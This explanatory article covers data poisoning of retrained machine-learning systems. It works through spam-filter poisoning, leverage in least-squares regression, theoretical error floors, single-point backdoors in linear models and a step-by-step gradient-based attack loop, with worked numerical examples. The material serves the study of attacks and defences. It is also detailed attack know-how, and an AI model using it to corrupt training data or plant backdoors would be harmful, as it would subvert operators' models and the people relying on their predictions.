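# Data poisoning of retrained machine-learning systems: how a small share of malicious training samples shifts predictions

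## How deployed models are retrained, and what poisoning them means

Data poisoning means deliberately corrupting the data a machine-learning model learns from in order to change its predictions. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) dates the first known attack to 2006, against software that wrote detection signatures for computer worms, and the first attack on spam filters to 2008. Both targets learned from traffic that strangers could send them. Many models now learn from data that strangers can send, because their operators keep training them after release.

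### Training and its loss

A model, for present purposes, is a formula with adjustable numbers (its parameters) that turns an input into a prediction. Training picks the parameters that make a measure of error, the loss, as small as possible on a set of examples with known answers. In linear regression the formula is

$$f(x) = w \cdot x + b$$

where $x$ is a list of numbers describing one case (a patient's age, weight and so on), $w$ holds one weight for each of those numbers, and $b$ is a constant. The answer $y$ is a number too, such as a drug dose or an interest rate. The difference between the recorded $y$ and the predicted $f(x)$ is the point's residual. The usual loss is the mean squared error (MSE), the average of the squared residuals over the $n$ training points:

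$$\mathrm{MSE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(f(x_i)-y_i\right)^2$$

Because the errors are squared, a point that the line misses by 10 units adds as much to the sum as a hundred points that it misses by 1. Moving the line slightly away from many ordinary points and towards one extreme point can therefore lower the MSE.

Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues describe their 2018 paper, *Manipulating Machine Learning*, as the first systematic study of poisoning in linear regression. They attacked ordinary least squares, the plain version, and variants that add a penalty to the loss so that the model does not fit noise. Ridge regression adds a multiple of the sum of the squared weights, which keeps all the weights small. LASSO adds a multiple of the sum of their absolute values, which tends to push some weights to exactly zero and so drops the least useful inputs. Elastic net mixes the two penalties.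 A model with a low error on its training examples may still predict new cases badly, so its builder also measures its mean squared error (MSE) on a separate test set.

### Why and how operators retrain

A model that is trained only once reflects the world as it was when the training data was collected. Joint guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), the US National Security Agency and other agencies defines data drift as a change in the statistical properties of a working system's inputs. For example, a data feed may switch from miles to kilometres, or a new type of malware may appear. Two organisations may also merge, and a security model may then mistake the staff's new habits of data access for an intrusion. The agencies regard the resulting loss of accuracy as natural and tell operators to update their models regularly.

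Models in other fields are retrained for similar reasons. Laishram and Phoha (2016) point out in *Curie* that, in a biometric login system, a valid user's walking pattern can change over time. NIST mentions that operators of industrial plants often retrain attack detectors on operating data because the sensor signals drift. Jagielski and colleagues describe a possible future use in medicine, where doctors would adjust treatment in real time using information from many patients.

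Retraining means fitting a deployed model again, or updating it, with data collected since deployment. Laishram and Phoha describe two designs. In incremental updating, the system adjusts the current model with each new batch, without ever retraining from scratch. In periodic retraining, the operator stores incoming data in a buffer and fits a new model at fixed intervals or as soon as performance falls below a threshold. Periodic retraining can be cumulative, using all the data kept so far, or sliding-window, using only the most recent data.

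The retraining method affects how long a malicious sample remains in use and how much influence it has. Suppose that 50 malicious samples arrive in a monthly batch of 1,000, and that the operator already holds 9,000 clean ones. Under cumulative retraining, the malicious samples make up 0.5% of the 10,000 and stay in the training set permanently. With a one-month window, they make up 5% of the training set but drop out a month later. Under incremental updating, the samples change the model's parameters. Later batches may weaken that effect, but deleting the samples from the stored data does not remove it. An attacker can also keep sending malicious samples, and researchers have simulated how the contamination builds up over many retraining cycles.

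### From a stranger's email to a training sample

In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues studied SpamBayes, a filter that learns from examples of spam and legitimate mail. They assumed that an organisation trains one filter on everyone's incoming mail and retrains it periodically, for example every week.

A stranger can add a training sample to a retrained spam filter by sending an email. If the organisation retrains on all its mail, the message is included automatically. If somebody labels the training set by hand, the message is still included, correctly labelled as spam. If the organisation retrains only on the filter's mistakes, the attacker has to write messages that the current filter misclassifies, which Nelson and colleagues thought possible.

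In this set-up, every attack message enters the training data labelled as spam, and the attacker controls its body but not its headers or label. SpamBayes scores each word by comparing how often it occurs in spam and in legitimate mail, so an attacker can raise the scores of ordinary business words by filling spam with them. In an invented example, the filter trains on 5,000 spam messages and 5,000 legitimate ones, and a supplier's name occurs in 4 of the spam messages and 20 of the legitimate ones. The name's raw spam score, on a scale from 0 to 1, is 4/(4+20), or about 0.17. Adding 100 attack messages that contain the name raises the score to about 0.84. The name then counts as strong evidence of spam when it appears in a genuine offer from the supplier.

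Different systems get their labels from different sources. Google tells administrators of its business email service that users' reports of "spam", "not spam" and "phishing" train Gmail to identify similar messages, and Google's *Understanding Gmail's spam filters* describes machine learning "powered by user feedback". Recipients therefore supply labels, and an attacker with accounts could in principle do the same. For malware, NIST notes that attackers can submit files to the platforms that collect them, but that anti-virus signatures or other outside methods assign the labels. Crowdsourced measurements may offer the least protection, because one participant can report both the input and the value the model is trained to predict.

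A poisoned point is a training sample that an attacker wrote or altered to change the trained model. Evasion, a more familiar attack, changes an input at prediction time, for example by misspelling a word to slip a message past a filter. It leaves the model unchanged, so the attacker must disguise each new message. A poisoned model can misclassify even mail from people who have never had any contact with the attacker.

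Telling poisoning from drift is harder. As a rule of thumb, the joint guidance says that gradual change in a system's performance is more likely to be drift, and abrupt, dramatic change is more likely to be an attack. That seems reasonable if the attacker adds the malicious samples quickly, but an attacker who spread them over several retraining cycles could cause gradual change that would be mistaken for drift.

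### What the attacker wants, knows and can do

The damage from poisoning depends on the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability. Researchers specify these in a threat model, and a result under one threat model may not hold under another.

In an availability attack, the attacker tries to make predictions worse in general, until the model is useless or nobody trusts it. In an integrity attack, the attacker tries to change predictions only on chosen inputs, so that the operator's routine accuracy checks show nothing odd. A backdoor is an integrity attack in which a chosen pattern in the input triggers the wrong prediction. NIST traces backdoors to BadNets, a 2017 attack on image classifiers. The attackers added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels to a class of their choice, and the trained classifier put any image with the patch into that class. To use a backdoor,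 an attacker therefore needs some control over the input at prediction time as well as over the training data.

(The literature does not use these words uniformly. For Nelson and colleagues, an availability attack is one that makes the filter block legitimate mail, even if the attacker cares about a single competitor's bid. Under the definitions above, blocking that one bid is an integrity attack. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of more than 100 papers, mostly speak of "indiscriminate" and "targeted" poisoning instead.)

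Availability and integrity attacks can be written as the same optimisation problem. The attacker chooses poisoned points so that a model fitted to the clean and poisoned data together will have a large error on some set of test cases. That set is a general sample for an availability attack and only the cases of interest for an integrity attack. This is called bilevel optimisation because the attacker's optimisation contains the learner's. Jagielski and colleagues set up their attacks in this form and tested only availability attacks, though they note that the derivation also applies to integrity attacks.

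Attackers differ in how much they know about the system. A white-box attacker knows the training data and the model, including its fitted parameters. Few real attackers know that much, but researchers study white-box attacks to analyse the worst case and stress-test defences, as both NIST and Cinà and colleagues explain. A black-box attacker has only substitute data or query access, which lets them submit inputs and see the predictions. Some attacks labelled "black-box" assume more knowledge than this. In Jagielski and colleagues' version, the attacker lacks the training data and the parameters but knows the input variables and the learning algorithm, and gathers a substitute dataset to estimate the rest. Under NIST's definitions, this is a grey-box attack, which falls between white-box and black-box.

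Capability covers what the attacker can do to the data. It includes how many points the attacker can poison and whether they can only add samples or also change existing ones. *Towards a Robust and Trustworthy Machine Learning System Development* (Xiong, Buffett and colleagues, 2021) ranks injecting data as a weaker power than modifying it, and an outsider who feeds data to a retrained system will usually have only the weaker one. Capability also includes which parts of a sample the attacker controls. A label-flip attack changes only the labels, while a clean-label attack alters the inputs, usually slightly, and leaves the labels correct. Jagielski and colleagues gave their attacker control of both the input values and the response $y$, which in regression can be any number in the permitted range rather than one of a few classes.

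Jagielski and colleagues scaled every variable to between 0 and 1 and confined the poisoned points to the same range. Without a limit like this, an attacker could use a single extreme value to shift a least-squares line as far as they liked.

### The poisoning rate

The standard measure of how much an attacker has contributed is the poisoning rate: poisoned points divided by all training points. With $n$ clean points and $p$ poisoned ones,

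$$\text{poisoning rate} = \frac{p}{n+p}$$

This rate is easily confused with the ratio of poisoned to clean points, $p/n$. Adding 25 poisoned points to 100 clean ones gives a ratio of 25% but a rate of 25/125, or 20%, because the training set now holds 125 points. The gap is small when few points are poisoned (adding 2 points to 100 gives a ratio of 2% and a rate of 1.96%) and widens as the proportion of poisoned points grows.

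Jagielski and colleagues describe the poisoning rate as the fraction of the training set that the attacker controls, but they print it as $n/N$, where $N = n+p$ is the total. That would be the clean share, 80% in the example. Their description and the rest of their equation both require $p/N$.

They also note that earlier work rarely went above 20% contamination. In crowdsourcing or network monitoring, an attacker can plausibly control only a small share of the participants or traffic, and with much more than 20% contamination, it may not be feasible to learn an accurate model. Cinà and colleagues consider poisoning up to 10% of the training set a small amount.

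A low poisoning rate can mean a large amount of malicious data, depending on what one counts. Nelson and colleagues found that SpamBayes became useless to most users when attack messages made up about 1% of the mail. But some of those messages contained an entire English dictionary. At 2% of the mail, the attack messages held roughly seven times as many words as the original dataset. The rate also depends on the denominator. The 50 samples in the earlier example are 5% of the latest batch and 0.5% of the cumulative store.

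### Kinds of evidence

Mathematical proofs can bound what any attacker within a stated threat model could achieve, even with methods not yet invented. A controlled experiment shows what one attack did to one model on one dataset, so a stronger attack might have done more. Simulated retraining accounts for the passage of time, but it relies on assumptions about how data arrives and what the operator keeps. Experiments on language models test whether findings from small models carry over to models trained on billions of words. Observing deployed systems can establish that people try to poison them, but outsiders can seldom work out the poisoning rate. Tests of defences show which attacks a defence stopped, but not how it would fare against an attacker who designed the poisoned points to get past it.

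## Theory: how far a few bad points can move a model

The simplest model that an attacker can poison is an average. Suppose that a website publishes the average of the interest rates that its visitors report. The clean reports have mean $m$, and a share $e$ of all reports comes from an attacker who always reports the value $B$. The published average is then

$$(1-e)\,m + eB = m + e(B-m)$$

so the attacker shifts it by the poisoning rate times the distance between $B$ and the clean mean. On a scale from 0 to 1, with a clean mean of 0.4, an attacker who supplies 2% of the reports can lower the average by at most 0.02 × 0.4 = 0.008 and raise it by at most 0.02 × 0.6 = 0.012. Those limits come entirely from the scale. If the website accepted any number, a single absurd report could move the average anywhere.

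A regression model gives the attacker more to work with, because each point has an input as well as a value.

### Leverage

Li, Lai and Cui, in *Optimal Feature Manipulation Attacks Against Linear Regression*, derive the exact change in a least-squares fit when an attacker adds one point to the clean data. For $k$ identical copies of the point, their formula becomes

$$\text{change in parameters} = \frac{k\,r}{1+kh}\,(X^{\top}X)^{-1}x, \qquad h = x^{\top}(X^{\top}X)^{-1}x$$

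Here $X$ is the table of clean inputs, with one row per point, and $x$ is the input of the poisoned point. Each row of $X$, like $x$, includes an extra 1 for the constant $b$. The number $r$ is the poisoned point's residual from the clean model, which is negative if the point lies below the line. Its leverage, $h$, measures how strongly the point can shift the fitted line and grows with the point's distance from the other inputs.

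By this formula, the prediction at the poisoned point moves a fraction $kh/(1+kh)$ of the way from the clean line to the attacker's value. The line hardly moves if $kh$ is tiny, and it passes almost exactly through the poisoned point if $kh$ is very large. With a single input variable and $n$ clean points, $h = (1+z^2)/n$, where $z$ is the distance of the poisoned input from the clean mean, in standard deviations.

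In a simple example, least squares fits the line $y = 0.2 + 0.4x$ to 98 clean points whose inputs have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Both variables run from 0 to 1. An attacker adds two points at (1, 0), for a poisoning rate of 2%. An input of 1 is five standard deviations above the mean, so $h$ = 26/98 = 0.265. The clean line predicts 0.6 there, so $r$ = −0.6, and the fraction in the formula is 2 × (−0.6)/(1 + 2 × 0.265) = −0.784. The slope entry of $(X^{\top}X)^{-1}x$ is (1 − 0.5)/(98 × 0.1²) = 0.510. Multiplying the two gives −0.4, which cancels the slope exactly. The new line is flat at 0.392, so the prediction at $x$ = 0.7 falls from 0.48 to 0.392.

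If the attacker puts the same two points at (0.5, 0) instead, the slope stays at 0.4 and every prediction drops by 0.008, just as the average did. The table adds two more positions.

| Position of the two poisoned points | Leverage of each | Residual from the clean line | New slope | Prediction at $x$ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No poisoned points | – | – | 0.400 | 0.480 |
| (0.5, 0) | 0.010 | −0.4 | 0.400 | 0.472 |
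| (1, 0.6) | 0.265 | 0 | 0.400 | 0.480 |
| (1, 0) | 0.265 | −0.6 | 0.000 | 0.392 |
| (0, 1) | 0.265 | +0.8 | −0.133 | 0.384 |

The effect of an attack depends on the position of the poisoned points as well as their share of the data. The points at (1, 0.6) have high leverage but don't move the fitted line, because they lie on the clean line. The points at (0.5, 0) have a large residual but very little leverage, so they move it only slightly. At $x$ = 0.7, the attack from (1, 0) lowers the prediction eleven times as much as the attack from (0.5, 0). The attacker would need 28 points at (0.5, 0), a poisoning rate of 22%, to get the same drop.

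An operator who watched only averages could not tell these two attacks apart. The flat line lowers the predictions for high inputs but raises those for low ones (from 0.32 to 0.392 at $x$ = 0.3), so the average prediction for clean cases drops by 0.008 in both attacks. The poisoned points' residuals would not help either, because the points end up 0.392 below the fitted line in both attacks.

For poisoned points at a fixed position, the effect depends only on their share of the training set, because $kh$ in the formula equals the ratio of poisoned to clean points times $1+z^2$. With 9,800 clean points instead of 98, the attacker would need 200 points at (1, 0) to flatten the line, again 2% of the training set.

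Poisoned points can have more leverage when a model has more inputs, even if each input stays within the same range. Suppose the model had ten independent inputs, each with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Two poisoned points with all ten inputs set to 1 would move the prediction where all ten inputs equal 1 by 84% of the way to the attacker's value. With only one input, two such points would move it 35% of the way.

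Attackers can also replace one distant point with many closer ones. Li and colleagues point out that, in a model without a constant, $K$ copies of a poisoned point have the same effect as the original if the attacker divides its inputs and its value by $\sqrt{K}$. One point 10 units from the origin therefore has the same effect as 100 points 1 unit away, and the closer points are harder to pick out as outliers. They also derive the best single point for changing one chosen weight, given a cap on the point's size. An attacker might use this to mislead an analyst, for example by shrinking a weight until its input looks irrelevant. Ridge regression does not change the form of the result. Its penalty reduces the leverage, but in a large dataset a mild penalty makes little difference in directions where the clean data vary a lot.

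### The breakdown point

Robust statistics is the study of estimates that stay useful when some of the data is bad. Its standard measure of resistance is the breakdown point, the smallest share of the data that an attacker must control to push an estimate arbitrarily far. One bad point among $n$ can move the average that far, so the average has a breakdown point of 1/$n$, which statisticians usually round to 0.

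The median has a breakdown point of 50%, so an attacker with less than half of the reports cannot push it outside the range of the clean ones. If an attacker adds two very low reports to 98 clean ones, the median moves one place down the ranking of the clean reports, however low the false reports are.

Least squares is as fragile as the average, because the change in its parameters is proportional to $r$. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, note that a single point can do unlimited damage under any convex loss that keeps growing with the residual. This includes absolute error, which copes well with extreme target values but not with extreme inputs. Some regression methods can withstand nearly 50% bad points. Repeated median regression, for example, finds the median slope of the lines from each point to all the others,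 then uses the median of those medians.

The breakdown point is less informative for systems that check the range of their data. In the worked example, all values lie between 0 and 1, so an attacker can't move the line arbitrarily far, but two points are enough to flatten it. Even a method with a breakdown point of 50% may shift noticeably when 2% of its training data is poisoned.

### A floor under the error

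Some loss is unavoidable however clever the learner is. Kearns and Li (1993), in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, studied learners that sort cases into two classes. Each training example is honest with probability $1-e$. With probability $e$, the attacker supplies any example they like. The attacker knows the correct rule, the distribution of the data and the learner's internal state, and has unlimited computing power. Against such an attacker, no learner can guarantee an error rate below

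$$\frac{e}{1-e}$$

which is about 2% at a 2% rate.

A small example shows where this number comes from. Suppose two candidate rules differ only on one type of case, which one labels "yes" and the other "no". Of 10,000 training examples, 9,800 are honest, and 200 of those are of the disputed type. The attacker writes the remaining 200 examples, all of the disputed type and all with the wrong label. The training set therefore has 200 "yes" and 200 "no" labels for that type, whichever rule is correct. If the learner settles on one rule, it will be wrong about the whole type whenever the other is correct. The disputed type makes up 200/9,800 of the honest cases, or 2.04%, which is $e/(1-e)$ for $e$ = 0.02.

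Collecting more data does not help, because the two labels would still balance. *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* states that the limit holds regardless of sample size. It also proves that as a learner approaches the limit, the number of examples it needs grows with the inverse square of the remaining margin.

The exact floor depends on the learner and the attacker. Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, explain that $e/(1-e)$ applies to learners that always give the same answer for the same case. A learner that answers partly at random can do better on average. In the small example above, tossing a coin for each disputed case would halve the worst error. The floor rises to $2e$, or 4% at a 2% rate, if the attacker can read the whole dataset and choose which examples to corrupt, instead of getting a random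 share of them. Outsiders can usually only add samples, so they are closer to the weaker attacker.

With unlimited computing time, a learner could get within a constant multiple of the floor against either attacker by searching all the candidate rules for the one that agrees with the most training examples. This search usually takes far too long. Kearns and Li found fast algorithms that reach the best possible tolerance for some families of rules, but proved that for others, coming close is at least as hard as improving on the best known methods for set cover, a classic optimisation problem. Blanc and colleagues found that the type of attacker can also make a large difference for fast learners. Under a standard cryptographic assumption and with a fixed input distribution, a fast learner can learn some families of rules despite a given rate of random-share corruption, but no fast learner can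 tolerate even a hundredth of that rate on those families if the attacker picks the examples.

Ordinary fitting can lose far more than the floor of about 2%. Suppose that a lender used the line from the worked example and approved everyone with a predicted score above 0.4. If the inputs are spread symmetrically, the clean line approves half of the applicants. The poisoned line is flat at 0.392 and approves nobody, so two poisoned points in 100 have changed half of the decisions. With a cut-off of 0.45 and normally distributed inputs, they would change about 11%. Defences can try to reduce such losses towards the floor. A defended model may even beat the floor on easy data, because the floor limits what a learner can guarantee for every possible distribution. The tests of defences address whether practical defences come with guarantees.

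### Which models a given poisoning rate can reach

Lu and colleagues fixed a target, a full set of parameters that an attacker wants the retrained model to have, and worked out how many poisoned points it takes to reach it.

Their method rests on the gradient of the loss, which records how fast the loss changes as each parameter changes. Training settles where the average gradient over the training set is zero. At the attacker's target, the clean data normally has an average gradient $g_{\text{clean}}$ that is not zero, so training on clean data alone would move away from the target. The attacker needs poisoned points whose average gradient $g_{\text{pois}}$ cancels it:

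$$(1-e)\,g_{\text{clean}} + e\,g_{\text{pois}} = 0$$

The smaller $e$ is, the larger $g_{\text{pois}}$ has to be, and the loss function determines how large it can get.

With squared error, a point's gradient grows without limit as its input and residual grow. An attacker who can place points anywhere can therefore move the model to any target at any poisoning rate above zero. On artificial data, Lu and colleagues reached the same target line at every rate they tested, with the poisoned points lying further from the clean data at lower rates. Li and colleagues' formula has the same tradeoff between the number of poisoned points and their distance.

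Logistic regression, which predicts the probability that a case belongs to one of two classes, behaves differently. To hold a bad target in place, the attacker needs points that the target model classifies correctly. But once the model is very confident about a point, that point contributes almost nothing to the gradient. The useful contribution of a single point peaks at about 0.28, wherever the attacker puts it. This gives a threshold for the ratio of poisoned to clean points:

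$$\tau = \frac{w \cdot g_{\text{clean}}}{0.28}$$

where $w$ holds the target parameters. For instance, if $w \cdot g_{\text{clean}}$ is 0.1, the attacker needs about 36 poisoned points for every 100 clean ones, a poisoning rate of 26%. Below the threshold no set of poisoned points produces the target, and above it some set does. Lu and colleagues call this jump a phase transition. They checked it on 200 artificial points in four clusters, using targets that misclassify every point. Their attack took accuracy from 100% to 0% once the ratio reached the threshold, and not before.

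The thresholds for drastic targets are high. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, a logistic regression target that lowered accuracy by 71 percentage points had a threshold of 1.15, which means the attacker would have to supply more than half of the training set. For four neural networks with less damaging targets, the thresholds ranged from 0.98 to 2.48. Crossing the threshold is necessary for neural networks but may not be sufficient.

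Poisoning rates below these thresholds can still do harm. With only 3 poisoned images per 100 clean ones, far below the threshold, the attack missed its target parameters but still lowered the accuracy of logistic regression on MNIST from 92% to about 69%. The drop was about half as large when the attackers had to keep pixel values within the range of the clean images. Lu and colleagues also point out that halving all the parameters of a linear classifier makes it less confident without changing its decisions, yet the halved target has a lower threshold. As the parameters shrink towards zero, so does the threshold. The phase transition therefore applies to reaching exact parameters, and an attacker who only wants wrong answers can choose targets that require fewer poisoned samples.

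Limiting the range of the points restores the threshold for least squares. In the worked example, flattening the line takes two points, because a single point leaves a slope of 0.08 even at the most damaging permitted position, (0, 1).

### The one-poison hypothesis

A single unrestricted point can ruin a least-squares model, but the damage would be obvious. In *Non-omniscient backdoor injection with a single poison sample*, Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) asked whether one point could plant a backdoor without changing other predictions. Earlier proofs assumed that the attacker either controlled a substantial share of the training data or knew every training point. The researchers' "one-poison hypothesis" is that an attacker with limited knowledge can backdoor any machine-learning model using one point, with near-certain success and without significant harm to its normal performance.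 They proved it for linear regression and linear classification.

The attack relies on a direction that the clean data hardly uses. For example, a loan form might have a field that is zero for every honest applicant. The attacker submits one application with a large number in that field and a value of their choice as the outcome. No clean point offsets it, so the model learns a weight for the field. The attacker can then steer the prediction for any application by filling in that field. Honest applicants still have a zero there, and Peinemann and colleagues prove that when the direction is completely unused, as it is here, the poisoned linear model gives them exactly the same predictions as the clean model would.

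One poisoned point is enough in an unused direction, whatever the size of the training set, because only the penalty on large weights limits its effect. With ridge regression, a poisoned point at distance $d$ along that direction has leverage $Cd^2$, where $C$ is a constant that is larger when the penalty is weaker. If $C$ is 1 and $d$ is 3, the leverage is 9, and by the leverage formula the model predicts nine tenths of the attacker's value at the poisoned point. The attacker can get the full value by entering a slightly larger number in the field at prediction time.

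An attacker who knows of no unused direction can pick one at random. When the data has many input features, a random direction is very likely to be almost perpendicular to every clean point, so each clean point interferes only slightly. But the interference adds up over the dataset, so the proof requires the attacker to place the malicious point at a distance that grows roughly in proportion to the number of clean points. One point can backdoor a linear model trained on a dataset of any size only because the attacker may place it as far out as necessary.

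In the latest version, the proof also assumes that the attacker knows the type of model, the training algorithm, the strength of the penalty, the number of training points, and limits on the size of the clean inputs and of the model's outputs. (The original version instead assumed that the attacker could estimate the mean and variance of the clean data along the chosen direction.) For regression, the attacker must also be able to query the trained model to work out how large the trigger should be. The latest version extends the result to some neural networks, but only very wide ones without constant terms, whose weights stay close to their random starting values.

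If the clean data uses the attacker's direction, the guarantee for ordinary predictions is weaker. Peinemann and colleagues show that the model's error on clean data is at most $1/(1-1/n)$ times its error on the mixture of clean and poisoned data, a factor of only 1.0005 for 2,000 training points. But this bound guarantees a low error on clean data only if the model fits the mixture well, which a linear model may be unable to do. In the worked example, a single point at (1, 0) lowers the slope from 0.40 to 0.16, because the same slope has to fit both the clean points and the poisoned one.

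Peinemann and colleagues also tested the attack on seven standard datasets with about 1,000 to 50,000 training points. Two were regression tasks with about 2,000 points each, one estimating the severity of Parkinson's symptoms from voice recordings and the other the age of shellfish from their measurements. One poisoned point, a rate of 0.05%, was enough to set the predictions for inputs that carried the trigger, though less precisely if the attacker could not query the model. Errors on clean data rose modestly in some cases. The poisoned points could be much smaller than the proof requires. In three of the seven datasets, including the Parkinson's one, they were no larger than the largest clean point. Only one dataset, of spam, also had a trigger that small. The researchers left avoiding detection to future work.

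Whether anyone could get such a point into a real training set depends on how the operator collects data, which no theorem covers. A loan form may reject entries in an unused field. The spammers in Nelson and colleagues' study could not choose how their emails were labeled. The points at (1, 0) in the worked example are within the permitted range but would stand out on a plot. The size of the effect on real data also has to be measured. The least-squares formula is exact, but its result depends on how the clean inputs are spread and correlated, and LASSO and neural networks have no equally simple formula. Researchers have therefore used gradients to search for the most harmful points in real datasets and measured the damage.

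## Experiments with gradient-optimised poisoning

Gradient-based poisoning began with classifiers. Jagielski and colleagues credit Biggio, Nelson and Laskov with pioneering it in 2012, against support vector machines, which separate two classes by the widest possible margin. In 2015 Xiao, Biggio and colleagues used a similar method against feature selection, the step that decides which inputs a model keeps. These early attacks copied randomly chosen training points, flipped the copies' labels and then used gradients to change the copies' inputs so that they did more harm. The flipped labels stayed fixed because class labels have no intermediate values. In regression the label is a number, so Jagielski and colleagues could use gradients to adjust it too in their 2018 attacks.

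### The problem the attacker solves

As a formula, the attacker's bilevel problem is

$$\max_{D_p}\; W(D',\theta^\star)\qquad\text{where}\qquad \theta^\star=\arg\min_{\theta}\, L(D_{\text{tr}}\cup D_p,\,\theta)$$

The learner fits the parameters $\theta^\star$ (the weights $w$ and the constant $b$) to the clean training data $D_{\text{tr}}$ and the poisoned points $D_p$ by minimising the training loss $L$. The attacker chooses $D_p$ to maximise $W$, the fitted model's error on some clean data $D'$.

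Trying positions one by one is impractical for all but the smallest models. A single poisoned point with ten inputs and a response has eleven numbers to set. With ten candidate values for each, there are 100 billion positions, and testing each one means fitting the model again. With a gradient, the attacker could find the small move that does the most harm. But the poisoned points affect $W$ only through $\theta^\star$ and don't appear in its formula, so the attacker first has to work out how the fitted model changes when a poisoned point moves.

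### A gradient through the fit

For least squares, this response has an exact formula. At the best fit, the gradient of the loss is zero:

$$\sum_i \left(f(x_i)-y_i\right)\begin{pmatrix}x_i\\1\end{pmatrix}=0$$

The sum runs over all training points, clean and poisoned. Suppose that the attacker nudges the input $x_c$ of one poisoned point. That point's term changes, so the sum is no longer zero, and refitting shifts $w$ and $b$ until it is zero again. The condition holds both before and after the nudge, so its total derivative with respect to $x_c$ has to be zero as well:

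$$\begin{pmatrix}x_c w^{\top}+(f(x_c)-y_c)\,I\\ w^{\top}\end{pmatrix}+A\,\frac{\partial\theta}{\partial x_c}=0,\qquad A=\sum_i\begin{pmatrix}x_i\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}x_i\\1\end{pmatrix}^{\top}$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix. The first term is the direct effect of the nudge with the fitted line held fixed, and the second is the effect of the line's movement. The only unknown is $\partial\theta/\partial x_c$, so this is a system of linear equations that a computer can solve directly.

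Changing the recorded value $y_c$ instead gives a simpler system, $A\,\partial\theta/\partial y_c=(x_c,1)$. In the worked example from the theory, the clean line is $y = 0.2 + 0.4x$ and two poisoned points are at (1, 0). Raising the value of one of them from 0 to 0.1 increases the prediction at $x$ = 1 by 0.017.

The last step is the chain rule:

$$\frac{\partial W}{\partial x_c}=\left(\frac{\partial\theta}{\partial x_c}\right)^{\top}\frac{\partial W}{\partial\theta}$$

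The second factor is an ordinary derivative of the error on clean data. The same method works for the penalised models. Ridge regression adds a constant to the diagonal entries of $A$ that correspond to the weights, and elastic net adds a smaller constant. For LASSO, Jagielski and colleagues use the same matrix as for plain least squares, because a penalty on absolute values has no curvature away from zero.

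### The loop

With this gradient, the attack is a hill climb with a refit after every step:

1. Copy $p$ clean training points at random, give the copies false values and fit the model to everything.
2. For the first poisoned point, compute the gradient of $W$ and move the point a short way in that direction.
3. If any coordinate has left the permitted range of 0 to 1, set it back to the nearest end.
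4. Refit the model, then do the same for the next poisoned point, until every one has moved.
5. Start another round, and stop when a whole round changes $W$ by less than 0.00001.

Jagielski and colleagues tried seven step sizes between 0.01 and 1 at a poisoning rate of 20% and kept the most damaging one. Whenever a step made no progress, they cut the step size by a quarter.

### Three choices

An attacker has three decisions to make before running this loop, and Jagielski and colleagues compared the options for each.

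One is the false value that each copy starts with. Inverse flipping (InvFlip) replaces $y$ with $1-y$, which is the closest thing in regression to flipping a label. Boundary flipping (BFlip) rounds $1-y$ to 0 or 1. The two methods differ most for values near the middle of the range. For example, a point with $y$ = 0.45 becomes 1 under BFlip but 0.55 under InvFlip, only 0.1 from the true value.

The attacker also decides whether to move only the inputs $x$, as in the attacks on classifiers, or $x$ and $y$ together.

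The attacker must still choose the data on which to measure $W$. The training objective uses the clean training points, plus the model's penalty on large weights, so the attacker needs no further data. The validation objective uses a separate set of clean points, which takes more effort to collect. But it measures the error on cases the model has not seen, which is what the attacker cares about.

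The baseline adapts Xiao and colleagues' attack. It uses InvFlip and the training objective, and moves only $x$. For each model and dataset, OptP is the combination that did the most damage. Jagielski and colleagues also tried many ways of picking the starting inputs and were surprised to find that none was much better than choosing at random.

### Where the poisoned points end up

For plain least squares, the gradient has a simple approximate form that shows where the points are heading. Jagielski and colleagues prove that raising the error on the clean training points is equivalent to raising the average squared gap between the new predictions and the clean model's:

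$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(f(x_i)-f_0(x_i)\right)^2$$

where $f_0$, with weights $w_0$, is the clean model. The derivative of this gap with respect to the parameters is $\tfrac{2}{n}\,C(\theta-\theta_0)$, where $C$ is the matrix $A$ computed from the clean points alone. If the clean inputs have the same mean and covariance as the whole training set, $C$ is a multiple of $A$, and the two matrices cancel in the chain rule. Up to a positive factor, that leaves

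$$\frac{\partial W}{\partial y_c}\;\propto\; f(x_c)-f_0(x_c)$$

$$\frac{\partial W}{\partial x_c}\;\propto\;\left(f_0(x_c)-f(x_c)\right)w+\left(f(x_c)-y_c\right)(w_0-w)$$

When a poisoned point lies below the line and has already pulled it down, the new prediction at $x_c$ is lower than the old one, so the first formula is negative and $y_c$ decreases further until it reaches 0. The second formula has two parts. The first moves $x_c$ in the direction in which the line rises, which widens the gap between the point and the line. The second moves $x_c$ towards inputs where the line has already dropped the most, where the point also has more leverage.

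The paper prints a different formula for the $x$-gradient, $(f(x_c)-f_0(x_c))(w_0-2w)$. The two formulas agree when the poisoned point lies on the clean line ($y_c=f_0(x_c)$), but an attacker has no reason to put it there. Elsewhere the printed formula can have the wrong sign. For example, with the two poisoned points at (1, 0), the fitted line is flat at 0.392 and the clean line predicts 0.6. The corrected formula gives 0.392 × 0.4 = +0.157, which pushes the points outwards, while the printed one gives −0.208 × 0.4 = −0.083, which pulls them back in. An exact calculation confirms that points slightly further out would do more damage. The error seems to come from the last simplification, because the preceding line in the paper's appendix is correct. It affects the explanation but not the experiments, because the attack computes its gradients from the full linear system.

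Jagielski and colleagues observe that the most effective poisoned points lie near the corners of the permitted range. The worked example shows how some points reach a corner and others do not. In the table, the attacker starts with two copies of a clean point on the line and moves them together in small steps, measuring the damage on the clean training points.

| Clean point copied | Starting value | What moves | End position | Rise in MSE |
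|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.4, 0.36) | 0.64 (InvFlip) | $x$ | (0, 0.64) | 0.00089 |
| (0.4, 0.36) | 1 (BFlip) | $x$ | (0, 1) | 0.00296 |
| (0.4, 0.36) | 0.64 (InvFlip) | $x$ and $y$ | (0, 1) | 0.00296 |
| (0.6, 0.44) | 0.56 (InvFlip) | $x$ | (0.65, 0.56) | 0.00001 |
| (0.6, 0.44) | 1 (BFlip) | $x$ | (0.93, 1) | 0.00076 |
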